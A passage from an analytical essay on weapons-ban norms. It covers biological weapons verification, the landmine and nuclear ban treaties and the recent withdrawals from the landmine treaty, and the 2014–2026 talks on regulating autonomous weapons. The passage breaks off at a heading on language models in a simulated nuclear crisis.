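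Russia makes the same accusation against the United States. On 9 April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's Security Council, said that Washington and its allies were breaking the BWC through more than 300 laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) notes that he offered no supporting documents. Moscow has made similar claims about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine since it invaded in 2022. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that in June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the departing head of American intelligence, released material describing about 40 laboratories in Ukraine that had studied pathogens. Studying pathogens does not breach the treaty, and the UN said in 2022 that it had no information about any breach. In November of that year, the UN Security Council rejected a Russian request for an investigation.

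When both treaties cover a weapon, governments seem to prefer to invoke the chemical one. Epibatidine, the toxin that Britain says killed Alexei Navalny, comes from frogs, so the BWC covers it as well. But Giordano points out in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* that governments have treated the case as a breach of the chemical convention, which, unlike the BWC, has laboratories and an organisation to receive the complaint.

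### Would inspections have changed the outcome?

Inspectors might have found the programme. In January 1991, after Pasechnik's defection, Soviet leaders let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts hid equipment and avoided questions, but the visitors left convinced that they had seen part of a weapons programme. Pasechnik had told them where to look, though.

Even in Iraq, where UN inspectors could go almost anywhere after the country's defeat in 1991, it took them until 1995 to make the government admit that it had produced biological weapons. Inspection is difficult partly because a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory. The United States made this argument in 2001 when it rejected a draft inspection agreement for the BWC. Its ambassador said that a cheat could still hide "significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", according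 to Wasil and colleagues. American officials also worried that inspectors would expose companies' secrets.

Novosti's *LAVROV UPOZORIO* reports that Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called in 2026 for a protocol to the treaty with effective, binding verification. Russia could make this call more credible by opening the three military institutes, as it promised to do in 1992.

Even imperfect inspections would have made cheating more difficult. Biopreparat could hardly have grown to tens of thousands of staff if foreigners had been able to demand a visit, and the story about infected meat would have been much harder to keep up for thirteen years. But in 1972 the Soviet Union refused foreign inspectors on its territory as a matter of principle, and it did not accept short-notice inspections for chemical weapons until 1987. If the BWC had required inspections, the Soviet government would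 probably not have signed, and its programme would have gone ahead without breaking any treaty.

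## Landmines and nuclear weapons: bans the main holders did not join

The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and secretly broke it. The countries that rely most on landmines and nuclear weapons refused to sign the later treaties banning them. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel landmines, and none of the nine nuclear powers has joined the 2017 treaty against nuclear weapons. Supporters of both treaties went ahead anyway because they expected a ban to stigmatize the weapon and so influence even countries that stayed out.

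### A mine treaty without the biggest armies

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close, sometimes decades after the war has ended. Six charities and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992, according to its yearly report, *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Governments first took up the problem under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that regulates weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. In May 1996 they agreed on rules about where and how armies may lay mines, but they did not ban mines.

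Canada then began separate talks. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Austria wrote the draft, and negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. President Clinton, who had called in 1994 for the eventual elimination of antipersonnel mines, wanted exceptions for Korea and for the antipersonnel mines that American forces scatter around antitank mines. The conference refused, and the United States withdrew. In December 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which took effect in March 1999.

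A few years earlier, the United States had also asked for special terms in the chemical weapons treaty, but gave them up when other governments objected. The governments at the Oslo conference could proceed without the United States because they would benefit from the ban whether or not the Americans joined. An exception for Korea would also have implied that mines were acceptable wherever an army needed them badly enough.

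Members must stop using, making and trading antipersonnel mines, destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten. The treaty has no inspectors. The campaign's researchers do most of the monitoring, using government reports, news and some field visits. A member can also ask another member for an explanation through the UN Secretary-General, as Thailand did in July 2025 after mines wounded its soldiers on the Cambodian border. Cambodia denied laying the mines.

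### What changed, inside and outside the treaty

By late 2025 the Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members, and 94 of them had together destroyed more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine still held stocks years after their deadlines for destroying them. More than 50 countries had once made antipersonnel mines, and as many as 40 had stopped. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines listed twelve remaining producers, all outside the treaty, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be actively making mines.

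The campaign estimates that states outside the mine ban treaty held about 160 million mines in 1999 and may now hold fewer than 50 million, including 26.5 million in Russia. Much of the fall may come from a new figure for China rather than from the norm. The campaign used to estimate China's stockpile at 110 million mines, but in 2014 China said it had fewer than five million, and nobody outside the country knows how it counted them.

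The evidence on trade is better. The campaign began publishing yearly reports in 1999, and until 2024 it never conclusively documented one government transferring antipersonnel mines to another. At least nine countries outside the treaty, including China, India, Russia and the United States, had formally suspended exports. They gave up little revenue by doing so, because mines are cheap. The American suspension began in October 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it, although the same concern about civilians may have motivated both.

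Casualties fell for over a decade and then rose again. Earlier editions of the campaign's report recorded about 9,000 people killed or hurt by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999, and fewer than 3,500 in 2013. The count for 2025 was 6,929, the highest in five years, and 84 per cent were civilians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Half of the casualties were in two countries outside the treaty, Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602).

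Governments that refused to join are responsible for only part of the remaining harm. In Syria, many of the victims were people returning to land that armies and rebels had mined during the civil war. Improvised mines, which mostly come from armed groups, caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than any other type. But factory-made antipersonnel mines, which a ban on states should reduce, caused 1,540 that year, three times as many as in 2020.

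Many states that have not joined the landmine ban still express support for it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 173 to 1, with 14 abstentions, to support the ban. Six of the governments that had not joined, including India, Iran and Pakistan, said they shared its humanitarian aims but had special security needs. Russia had abstained every year until 2023 but has voted against the ban since then, after laying at least thirteen types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine.

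### How far the United States changed

The United States last used antipersonnel mines on a large scale in 1991, in Iraq and Kuwait. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* records only one use since then, of a single mine in Afghanistan in 2002. This restraint is striking because the country was at war for most of those years and had not joined the treaty banning the mines.

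American commanders also had practical reasons to avoid mines. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that they could find no clear evidence that American mines had hurt Iraqi forces in 1991, and that some officers had worried about their own troops running into them. In Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001, American soldiers patrolled roads and villages where mines would have endangered them as much as the insurgents. The norm gave commanders another reason, because nearly every NATO ally had joined the treaty, which forbids members to help anyone lay mines. These reasons applied whether or not American leaders thought mines were wrong.

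Written US policy suggests that acceptance of the landmine ban never spread far beyond the Democratic Party. In June 2014 the Obama administration stopped producing antipersonnel mines and promised to look "diligently" for ways to join the Mine Ban Treaty, Just Security reported. That September it limited their use to the Korean peninsula. The first Trump administration removed the limit in 2020 and allowed mines that destroy or deactivate themselves anywhere a senior commander wanted them, according to the Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines*. Biden called that "reckless" and restored the restrictions in 2022.

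In November and December 2024, the Biden administration announced two shipments of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, although its own 2022 policy had banned any transfer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*. At least 29 countries expressed concern. Ukraine, a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, had asked for the mines and thanked the United States for them.

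On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, head of what is now the Department of War (2025), ordered a review of landmine policy and argued that the weapons have an important role. He wanted to lift geographic limits on their use and asked for a new policy within 90 days, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. Researchers have since found images suggesting that American aircraft scattered mines in Iran in March 2026, and the White House has declined to comment. The campaign's latest report, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades* (2026), describes them as antivehicle mines, which the treaty doesn't cover.

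Stigma and allied opinion may have made landmines, already an unattractive weapon, even less attractive to American leaders, but they did not bind an administration that wanted to use them. The 2014 and 2022 restrictions were not treaty obligations, so the next president could cancel them without withdrawing from a treaty.

### Five countries leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said that military threats to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced on 1 April that Finland intended to leave. No country had left the treaty before.

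| Country | Left | Gave notice |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 December 2025 | 27 June 2025 |
| Finland | 10 January 2026 | 10 July 2025 |
| Poland | 20 February 2026 | 20 August 2025 |

Lithuania had already broken a similar taboo on 6 March 2025, when it became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a 2008 ban on bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives.

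The threat from Russia was real, but the countries' own commanders had recently said they could manage without mines. In January 2024 the head of Latvia's armed forces said there were far more efficient weapons, and that guarding minefields around the clock would take too many people. His Estonian counterpart told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could be defended without leaving the treaty. Finland's forces had said in 2022 that they did not see antipersonnel mines as a critical capability, and its prime minister conceded in 2025 that the country faced no immediate military threat.

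British commanders talked Churchill out of using gas in 1944, but in 2025 the politicians went ahead although officers had seen no need for mines. Those officers had said only that mines were of little use, which doesn't show that they thought mines were wrong, and an army can change its mind about a weapon's usefulness as it watches a war next door. Poland's plans suggest that it wants mines. It intends to buy almost 15 million, and officials have talked of exporting some to allies, while Finland plans to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). With that purchase, Poland would hold more antipersonnel mines than any country except Russia.

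All five had voted for the treaty every year at the UN and had condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. They accepted the treaty sincerely enough to give notice and wait the required six months before leaving, when they could have made mines secretly. But their acceptance seems to have depended on feeling safe. Finland and Poland became full members only in 2012, when a Russian attack seemed unlikely.

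Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the treaty and joined at least 21 other members in expressing concern about the withdrawals. Its border with Russia is short and in the far north, so it has less to fear than Finland. It had also hosted the Oslo negotiations and spent decades paying for mine clearance. Its geography and its past support for the ban probably both help explain why it stayed when Finland left.

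The treaty does not let a member withdraw while it is at war, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. It argued that it had relied on the Budapest Memorandum when it joined, and that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed its circumstances. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that the other members replied that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". In April 2025 Ukraine had still told them that it did not make antipersonnel mines, while volunteers advertised online for money to 3D-print thousands.

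The five states that left the treaty faced few consequences. The UN Secretary-General, the Red Cross and 101 Nobel laureates protested, but even the International Campaign to Ban Landmines called the reaction of other members relatively muted. Few European governments wanted to punish an ally for preparing against Russia. New members have partly offset the departures. Lebanon joined during a conflict, after Tonga and the Marshall Islands, and the treaty now has 162 members.

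### The same strategy against nuclear weapons

Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) deliberately copied the landmine campaign. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people, and Austria then collected signatures for a pledge to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" the weapons. Because the nuclear powers could block anything in the usual disarmament forums, supporters took the matter to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In July 2017 a conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which had lobbied for it, won that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

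The treaty bans developing, testing, making, holding and using nuclear weapons, and threatening to use them. It also bans hosting another country's nuclear weapons. Unlike the NPT, which recognises five nuclear powers, it applies the same rules to all its members.

Supporters of the nuclear ban do not expect the nuclear powers to sign soon, but they expect it to influence the people those governments depend on. Banks and pension funds that avoid investing in illegal weapons would stop financing the companies that make warheads and missiles. Voters in allied countries would ask why their governments host American bombs or rely on American nuclear threats. Officials and scientists would become less proud of working on the weapons. Eventually a nuclear power would decide that its weapons were more trouble than they were worth and negotiate to get rid of them.

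The history of the nuclear taboo gives this theory some support, because protesters and non-nuclear governments constrained Eisenhower and Nixon against their wishes. But they were pressing those presidents not to use nuclear weapons, which left the arsenal and its deterrent effect in place. For the theory to be right, the same kind of pressure would also have to get governments to give up the arsenal itself.

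### The case against the nuclear ban

When the conference adopted the treaty, the United States, Britain and France said they would never join. They argued that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and north Asia for over seventy years and that the ban would not eliminate a single weapon. NATO added in 2020 that the treaty had no strong system for checking compliance and could undermine the NPT.

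The complaint about verification is partly fair. The treaty leaves its members to name an authority to supervise disarmament if a nuclear power joins, and it does not require every member to accept the stricter inspections introduced in 1997. The complaint about the NPT is weaker, because members of the new treaty remain bound by the NPT, and disputes among the nuclear powers have damaged it more visibly.

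A more serious objection is that campaigners can march, sue and lobby shareholders in London or Brussels, but hardly in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang. If stigmatizing nuclear weapons worked only in democracies, it would disarm only one side. The treaty's defenders answer that deterrence could fail by accident at any time, and that they are asking the nuclear powers to disarm together. But stigma would not necessarily affect rival governments at the same speed.

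### Looking for effects

The treaty took effect in January 2021 and now has 75 members, and another 26 countries have signed but not ratified it. Most members are in Latin America, Africa, South-East Asia and the Pacific. South Africa and Kazakhstan, which both gave up nuclear weapons, are also members. No NATO country has joined, and neither have Japan, South Korea or Australia.

The United States has tried to stop the treaty, which is the clearest sign that it takes the treaty seriously. In 2017 the US defence secretary, James Mattis, warned Sweden that signing could harm military cooperation. Sweden had voted for the text, but decided in 2019 not to sign it and joined NATO in 2024. In October 2020 the United States wrote to countries that had ratified the treaty, telling them they had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw.

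Some American allies moved a little towards the treaty and then back. Australia's Labor Party promised in 2018 to sign it in government, but has not done so since taking office in 2022. Germany and Norway sent observers to the members' first two meetings, in 2022 and 2023, but not to the third, in March 2025. Russia's invasion had made American nuclear protection look more valuable to them, much as it made mines look more valuable to Finland.

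Some investors changed their policies on nuclear weapons. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, said in January 2018 that it would sell its shares in companies that make them, citing changes in society, including internationally. Norway's state oil fund, however, had excluded such companies more than ten years before the treaty. These companies sell mainly to governments, which buy regardless of what shareholders think, so divestment seems unlikely to slow a weapons programme.

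The nuclear ban treaty has had no visible effect on arsenals or doctrine. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and officials expect the number to grow, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). New START has expired, leaving American and Russian strategic forces without binding treaty limits for the first time since 1972, and both countries have given nuclear weapons a larger role in their plans.

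The members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. Consensus was easier than at the NPT conference in May because the countries that had quarrelled there over arsenals or Iran's bombed nuclear sites were not members. According to ABC Color's *Los países del tratado antinuclear ofrecen diálogo a las potencias* (2026), the members promised to stigmatise possession by any country and to challenge the "fallacy" of deterrence. They also agreed on a voluntary scheme to match victims of nuclear use and testing with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund.

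All nine nuclear powers boycotted the conference, but its South African president, Xolisa Mabhongo, claimed that the treaty's norms were already affecting them. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that Melissa Parke, who leads the anti-nuclear campaign, cited as evidence Britain's newly opened inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France's expansion of its compensation law for test victims. The conference may have influenced the timing, but veterans and Polynesians had been pressing both governments for decades, and paying for past tests does not commit a government to giving up any warheads.

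### Why one holdout matters more for nuclear weapons

The Mine Ban Treaty has produced measurable results even though the most powerful states did not join, partly because its members had tens of millions of mines to destroy. The TPNW has produced no comparable results. Its members had no nuclear weapons when they joined, and almost all had already promised under the NPT not to acquire any.

Landmines also differ from nuclear weapons in that each country that gives them up reduces the harm. Suppose ten countries each lay mines that injure 500 people a year. If eight stop, injuries fall from 5,000 to 1,000. Clearing a field in Mozambique protects the farmers there whether or not Russia signs the treaty. The harm from cheating also depends on its scale, so a treaty without inspectors can still work if a government hides a few thousand mines.

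Suppose that eight of the nine nuclear powers disarm. The world would be safer in some ways, because there would be fewer weapons to launch by mistake and no two countries could fight a nuclear war. But the ninth could destroy any city without fearing nuclear retaliation, and its threats would be more effective. A state that secretly kept a few warheads would have the same advantage. Each of the eight therefore has a reason not to disarm until the ninth does, which makes every nuclear power a critical state, one whose absence defeats the purpose of the norm.

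The contrast between landmines and nuclear weapons is not absolute. Finland's leaders came to think that giving up mines was unwise while Russia kept millions, so a country that stays out of a mine ban can also lead members to leave it. Their departure will mainly hurt people who live near any new minefields, and the ban's benefits in Africa and Latin America will remain. A nuclear ban that only some countries joined would also achieve something, because American bombs would have to leave Belgium or Germany if either joined. But those bombs could go back to the United States, which would leave the number of warheads unchanged.

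## Autonomous weapons: negotiating a rule while armies build the systems

A landmine explodes without anyone choosing the victim. Newer weapons can use cameras, radar and software to attack targets that no person has chosen, and governments have argued since 2014 about whether to ban or restrict them. Most armies do not yet depend on such weapons, so a rule agreed soon would require them to give up less than the landmine ban did. But the talks have moved slowly, and the war in Ukraine has given armies new reasons to want the weapons.

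### What makes a weapon autonomous

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or where and when. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if the pilot picks the target. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and Israel's Harpy drone, built in the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it.

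Governments argue over the definition of an autonomous weapon because it determines which weapons a rule would cover. In 2018 China proposed a definition that hardly any real weapon would meet. The weapon would have to be lethal, run without human intervention for its whole mission, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately and learn to do things its makers did not expect. Armies would not want such a weapon, so China could support banning it without giving anything up.

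In September 2026 an expert group of governments agreed on a broader description. It covers weapons and technological components that work together and can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by an operator. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had required the parts to be "functionally integrated".

Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that dropping those two words could widen what counts as part of an autonomous weapon. Under the old wording, a weather station that sent data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery could fire without it. Modern forces connect many sensors and computers, and the ones that find, check and attack a target may change from one strike to the next. Under the new wording, any of them might count because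 it could contribute to an attack. Governments might then have to review the legality of equipment that people don't usually think of as a weapon.

Other parts of the definition are open to argument. Read literally, it leaves out a system that maims people or destroys only empty vehicles. It also doesn't settle whether a soldier who approves attacks across a whole area in advance has "intervened" in each one.

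### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus and failed to agree on a landmine ban in 1996. Informal talks began in May 2014, and the members set up an expert group in 2016. In 2023 they told the group to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. That wording let countries that opposed a treaty join the drafting without conceding that there should be one.

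Support for moving on to real negotiations grew. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that thought the draft was good enough to start from (Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026)). A year later the group had grown to 76 countries, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. They could have gone ahead under the majority rules that produced the landmine and nuclear bans.

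The group needed consensus, which allowed the United States and Russia to weaken the text. Both prefer national guidelines to binding law, and The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility over how people exercise judgment. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, required that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that senior officials review some of them before development and again before use. It did not require a person to approve each attack.

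Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that, in the last hours of the talks, the text lost its references to the design and development of the weapons, to ethics, and to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The final text also covers only the laws of war, where the draft had referred to international law in general. It still states that complying with those laws requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply.

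Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and is not a neutral judge of the text, but the loss of "design and development" is serious. Without those words, a rule would limit how armies use autonomous weapons but leave armies free to build and store them. The Geneva Protocol likewise banned the use of gas but not its production or storage, and its members kept large stocks for decades.

### The votes in New York

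Austria and other supporters of a treaty have also taken the matter to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. A committee on disarmament votes on each resolution first, usually in early November, and the full Assembly votes in December.

| Year | Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
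| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

In the first committee vote, Russia, India, Belarus, Mali and Niger voted against the resolution, while China and Israel were among those abstaining, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. In 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed the resolution. The United States voted in favour under President Biden in 2023 and 2024 and against under President Trump in 2025.

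Small changes in the vote totals mean little, because they depend on which countries are present. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the rise from 161 votes in committee to 166 in the General Assembly in 2024 to five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, whose votes the committee had not recorded in favour. The content of the resolutions changed more. The first mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the third called on the experts in Geneva to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 countries supported a committee resolution that called for negotiating an agreement.

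Most of the world's governments say they want a rule. Egypt's delegate explained her country's 2023 vote by arguing that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill (UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). But General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and most of the countries that voted in favour were not about to build such weapons. The votes are a better measure of how widely the expectation is shared than of how much any government would give up for it.

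### The review conference of November 2026

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted a binding agreement finished by the end of 2026. When the CCW's members met that November for their five-yearly review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating one. Russia objected to the procedure from the first day, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that its objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled.

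The conference ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Members will "elaborate" an agreement by 2028. They chose that word because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will also recommend whether the agreement should be binding. Any single member can still block the result.

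Diplomats told the Guardian, as reported in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept. The Americans still resisted a binding treaty. They said that President Trump and President Xi Jinping had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week. Israel also opposed binding commitments. India had resisted earlier. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists India, Israel, Russia and the United States as countries that exploited the consensus rule.

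Antena 3 describes China, Iran, Ukraine and European countries as generally supportive of a new protocol or open to one, but says that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which all develop weapons that use AI, preferred a non-binding agreement. China's openness is hard to interpret. A government can support a treaty without expecting to be bound by it if it thinks Russia will block it, and China may still want the narrow definition of autonomous weapons it proposed in 2018. China's position would be clearer if Russia stopped objecting and negotiators proposed a broad definition.

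The seven countries could take their proposal elsewhere, as the supporters of the landmine ban did, and try to stigmatise the weapons even if the countries most likely to build them don't take part. In a working paper for the August session, the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) already went further than the Geneva text by recommending a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Such a ban would leave the ships' guns and the Harpy legal, at least when they attack equipment.

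Meanwhile, armies keep developing the technology. Activists say that drones able to choose and strike targets have already appeared in some wars, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), although no army has introduced them widely. In Ukraine, radio jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides have fitted some drones with software that keeps following a target after the signal is lost. A person has usually picked the target first, but jamming gives commanders a strong reason to let the drone find its own. Outsiders often can't tell how much a person was involved in a particular attack.

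Israel and the United States have also used AI to suggest targets in Gaza and Iran, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. These systems fall outside the Geneva definition if an officer approves each strike, even with very little time to check it. A rule against machines that fire on their own could make such systems look acceptable by comparison. Tannenwald saw the same permissive effect in the nuclear taboo.

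### Promises outside a treaty

Governments that oppose binding rules have offered voluntary ones. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, and the first was held in The Hague in February 2023. The United States announced its own political declaration there and revised it that November.

| Text | Who supported it | Who did not | What it asks |
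|---|---|---|---|
| Hague call to action, February 2023 | More than 60 countries, including the United States and China | Israel attended but did not sign; the hosts did not invite Russia | Responsible use of military AI |
| American political declaration, 2023 | 58 countries by November 2024 | China, Russia, India | Legal reviews, testing, senior oversight, a way to switch systems off |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 countries, including the United States | China | The same kind of safeguards, and human control over nuclear use |
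| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The United States and China | Other nuclear powers took no part | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | The United States, China | Human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command |

None of these texts forbids an autonomous weapon. Under the American declaration, governments should make sure that people are properly trained on the systems and can shut them down if they malfunction. Any sensible army would want this anyway, which helps explain why so many countries endorsed the declaration. It may also do some good, since officers who must document tests and name the person responsible have more chances to stop a bad weapon. But it has no inspectors, and a government that ignores it breaks no law.

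Support among the most important countries has shrunk. The United States and China both signed in The Hague, only the United States signed in Seoul, and neither signed in Spain, three years after the first summit. Reuters quoted the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, as calling the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want limits but fear restricting themselves while rivals move ahead. The security model explains military AI in the same way. The American position also changed after a new president took office, as it did on landmines, and a policy that depends on who is president is weak evidence that the country accepts a norm.

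The clearest agreement concerns nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments' accounts include a promise to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little by promising this, since no leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war without human approval, and neither government offered a way to check the other's compliance. Still, China had refused a similar sentence in Seoul two months earlier, when it was part of a longer text written by other countries.

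The same governments resist wider discussion of the subject. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9 for a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. The nine included Russia, France, Israel and North Korea, according to UN records. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States had already opposed the resolution in committee. France and the United States had promised in 2022, together with Britain, to keep people in control of nuclear launches, so their votes probably reflect a dislike of scrutiny by other countries more than a wish to let machines make launch decisions.

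### Why the ban on blinding lasers worked

CCW members have banned a weapon before armies came to depend on it. On 13 October 1995, at the convention's first review conference, in Vienna, they adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The protocol forbids using them or transferring them to anyone. It has no inspectors and does not explicitly ban making or keeping them.

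Blinding lasers already existed. A Chinese company was offering one for sale that year, and the United States had several programmes. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue in 1986, and the Red Cross then brought together doctors, lawyers and officers to study it. In 1995 Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes, and veterans' groups spoke about losing one's sight. The Pentagon had opposed a ban, but in September 1995 it renounced lasers specifically designed to blind, and the army soon cancelled a rifle-mounted one. China, Russia, India and Israel had joined the protocol by the end of 2000, and the United States joined in 2009.

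In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's 2012 directive, and Megan Lamberth offer a way to explain this success. They first ask whether states find a ban desirable, which depends on how horrible or destabilising the weapon seems compared with its military value. They then ask whether a ban is feasible, which depends on whether the rule draws a clear line, whether states can check compliance, and how many states have to take part.

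Blinding lasers do well on most of these points. People find deliberate blinding especially cruel, and armies gain little from it because they can usually shoot a soldier they can see. American officers also had to consider that cheap lasers could blind their own pilots. The protocol draws a fairly clear line by banning only lasers designed to blind, so armies can keep the ones they need, such as those that measure distance and guide bombs. It could work without inspectors because a few hidden lasers would not decide a war.

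Blinding weapons had little military value, so we can learn little from this case about how much the norm restrained anyone. No army is known to have faced a battle that it could win only by blinding people. The norm probably had its effect earlier, by making it embarrassing to develop a weapon that officers could do without.

Banning a weapon early does not guarantee success, as the 1899 ban on gas shells shows. The conference that adopted it also placed a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but states still bombed cities once aircraft could carry enough bombs. An early ban seems to last when the weapon stays marginal.

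Autonomous weapons do worse on Scharre and Lamberth's test. Their military value is rising, since jamming makes remote control unreliable and software can react faster than a person. Not everyone finds them horrible, because supporters argue that a well-designed weapon could hit fewer civilians than a frightened soldier would. Human control is harder to define than permanent blindness. Compliance is even harder to check, because a software update could let a drone that once needed a pilot's approval attack without it, and the drone would look the same to an inspector. Drones are also cheap enough that dozens of countries and many armed groups could build them.

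Scharre and Lamberth therefore expect more from narrow rules than from a ban on all military AI. The Red Cross's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people is fairly narrow, because it singles out the use that most people find repugnant. Weapons that never attack people would still have considerable military value. But infantry remain a major target in Ukraine, so armies would give up more even under this rule than they did under the ban on blinding lasers.

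### What nuclear history suggests

In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas starts from Sagan's three models and draws three lessons from the control of nuclear weapons.

His first point is that states can slow the spread of a weapon by building norms into institutions, as they did with the NPT. Fear of rivals is then only one influence on governments, and a race to acquire military AI is not inevitable. This is right up to a point, but the NPT had the backing of both superpowers, which could also control the rare materials that a bomb needs. Nobody can ration software in the same way, and in Geneva the United States and Russia have been the ones holding back a binding rule.

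Maas's second lesson is that a small, organised community of experts can do a lot to bring about arms control. In the 1960s, American scientists and strategists came to believe that defences against missiles would make nuclear war more likely, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. They persuaded their own government and talked to Soviet colleagues, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences. AI researchers have campaigned against autonomous weapons since at least 2015. One of them, Max Tegmark, complained after the November conference that governments were content to "just talk" for a fourteenth year. Unlike him, several of the earlier experts worked in or advised the government, and they could show each superpower that a limit served its own security.

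The last lesson concerns accidents, which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued are normal in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another quickly, because nobody can foresee every combination of small faults. Sagan found many near-accidents in the history of American nuclear forces. Maas expects the same of much military AI, and concludes that promises of "meaningful human control" will often be inadequate. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A rule that only requires a person to be present would not have prevented these deaths, because crews were already supervising the system. They had seconds to decide and trusted its mistaken identification.

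### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

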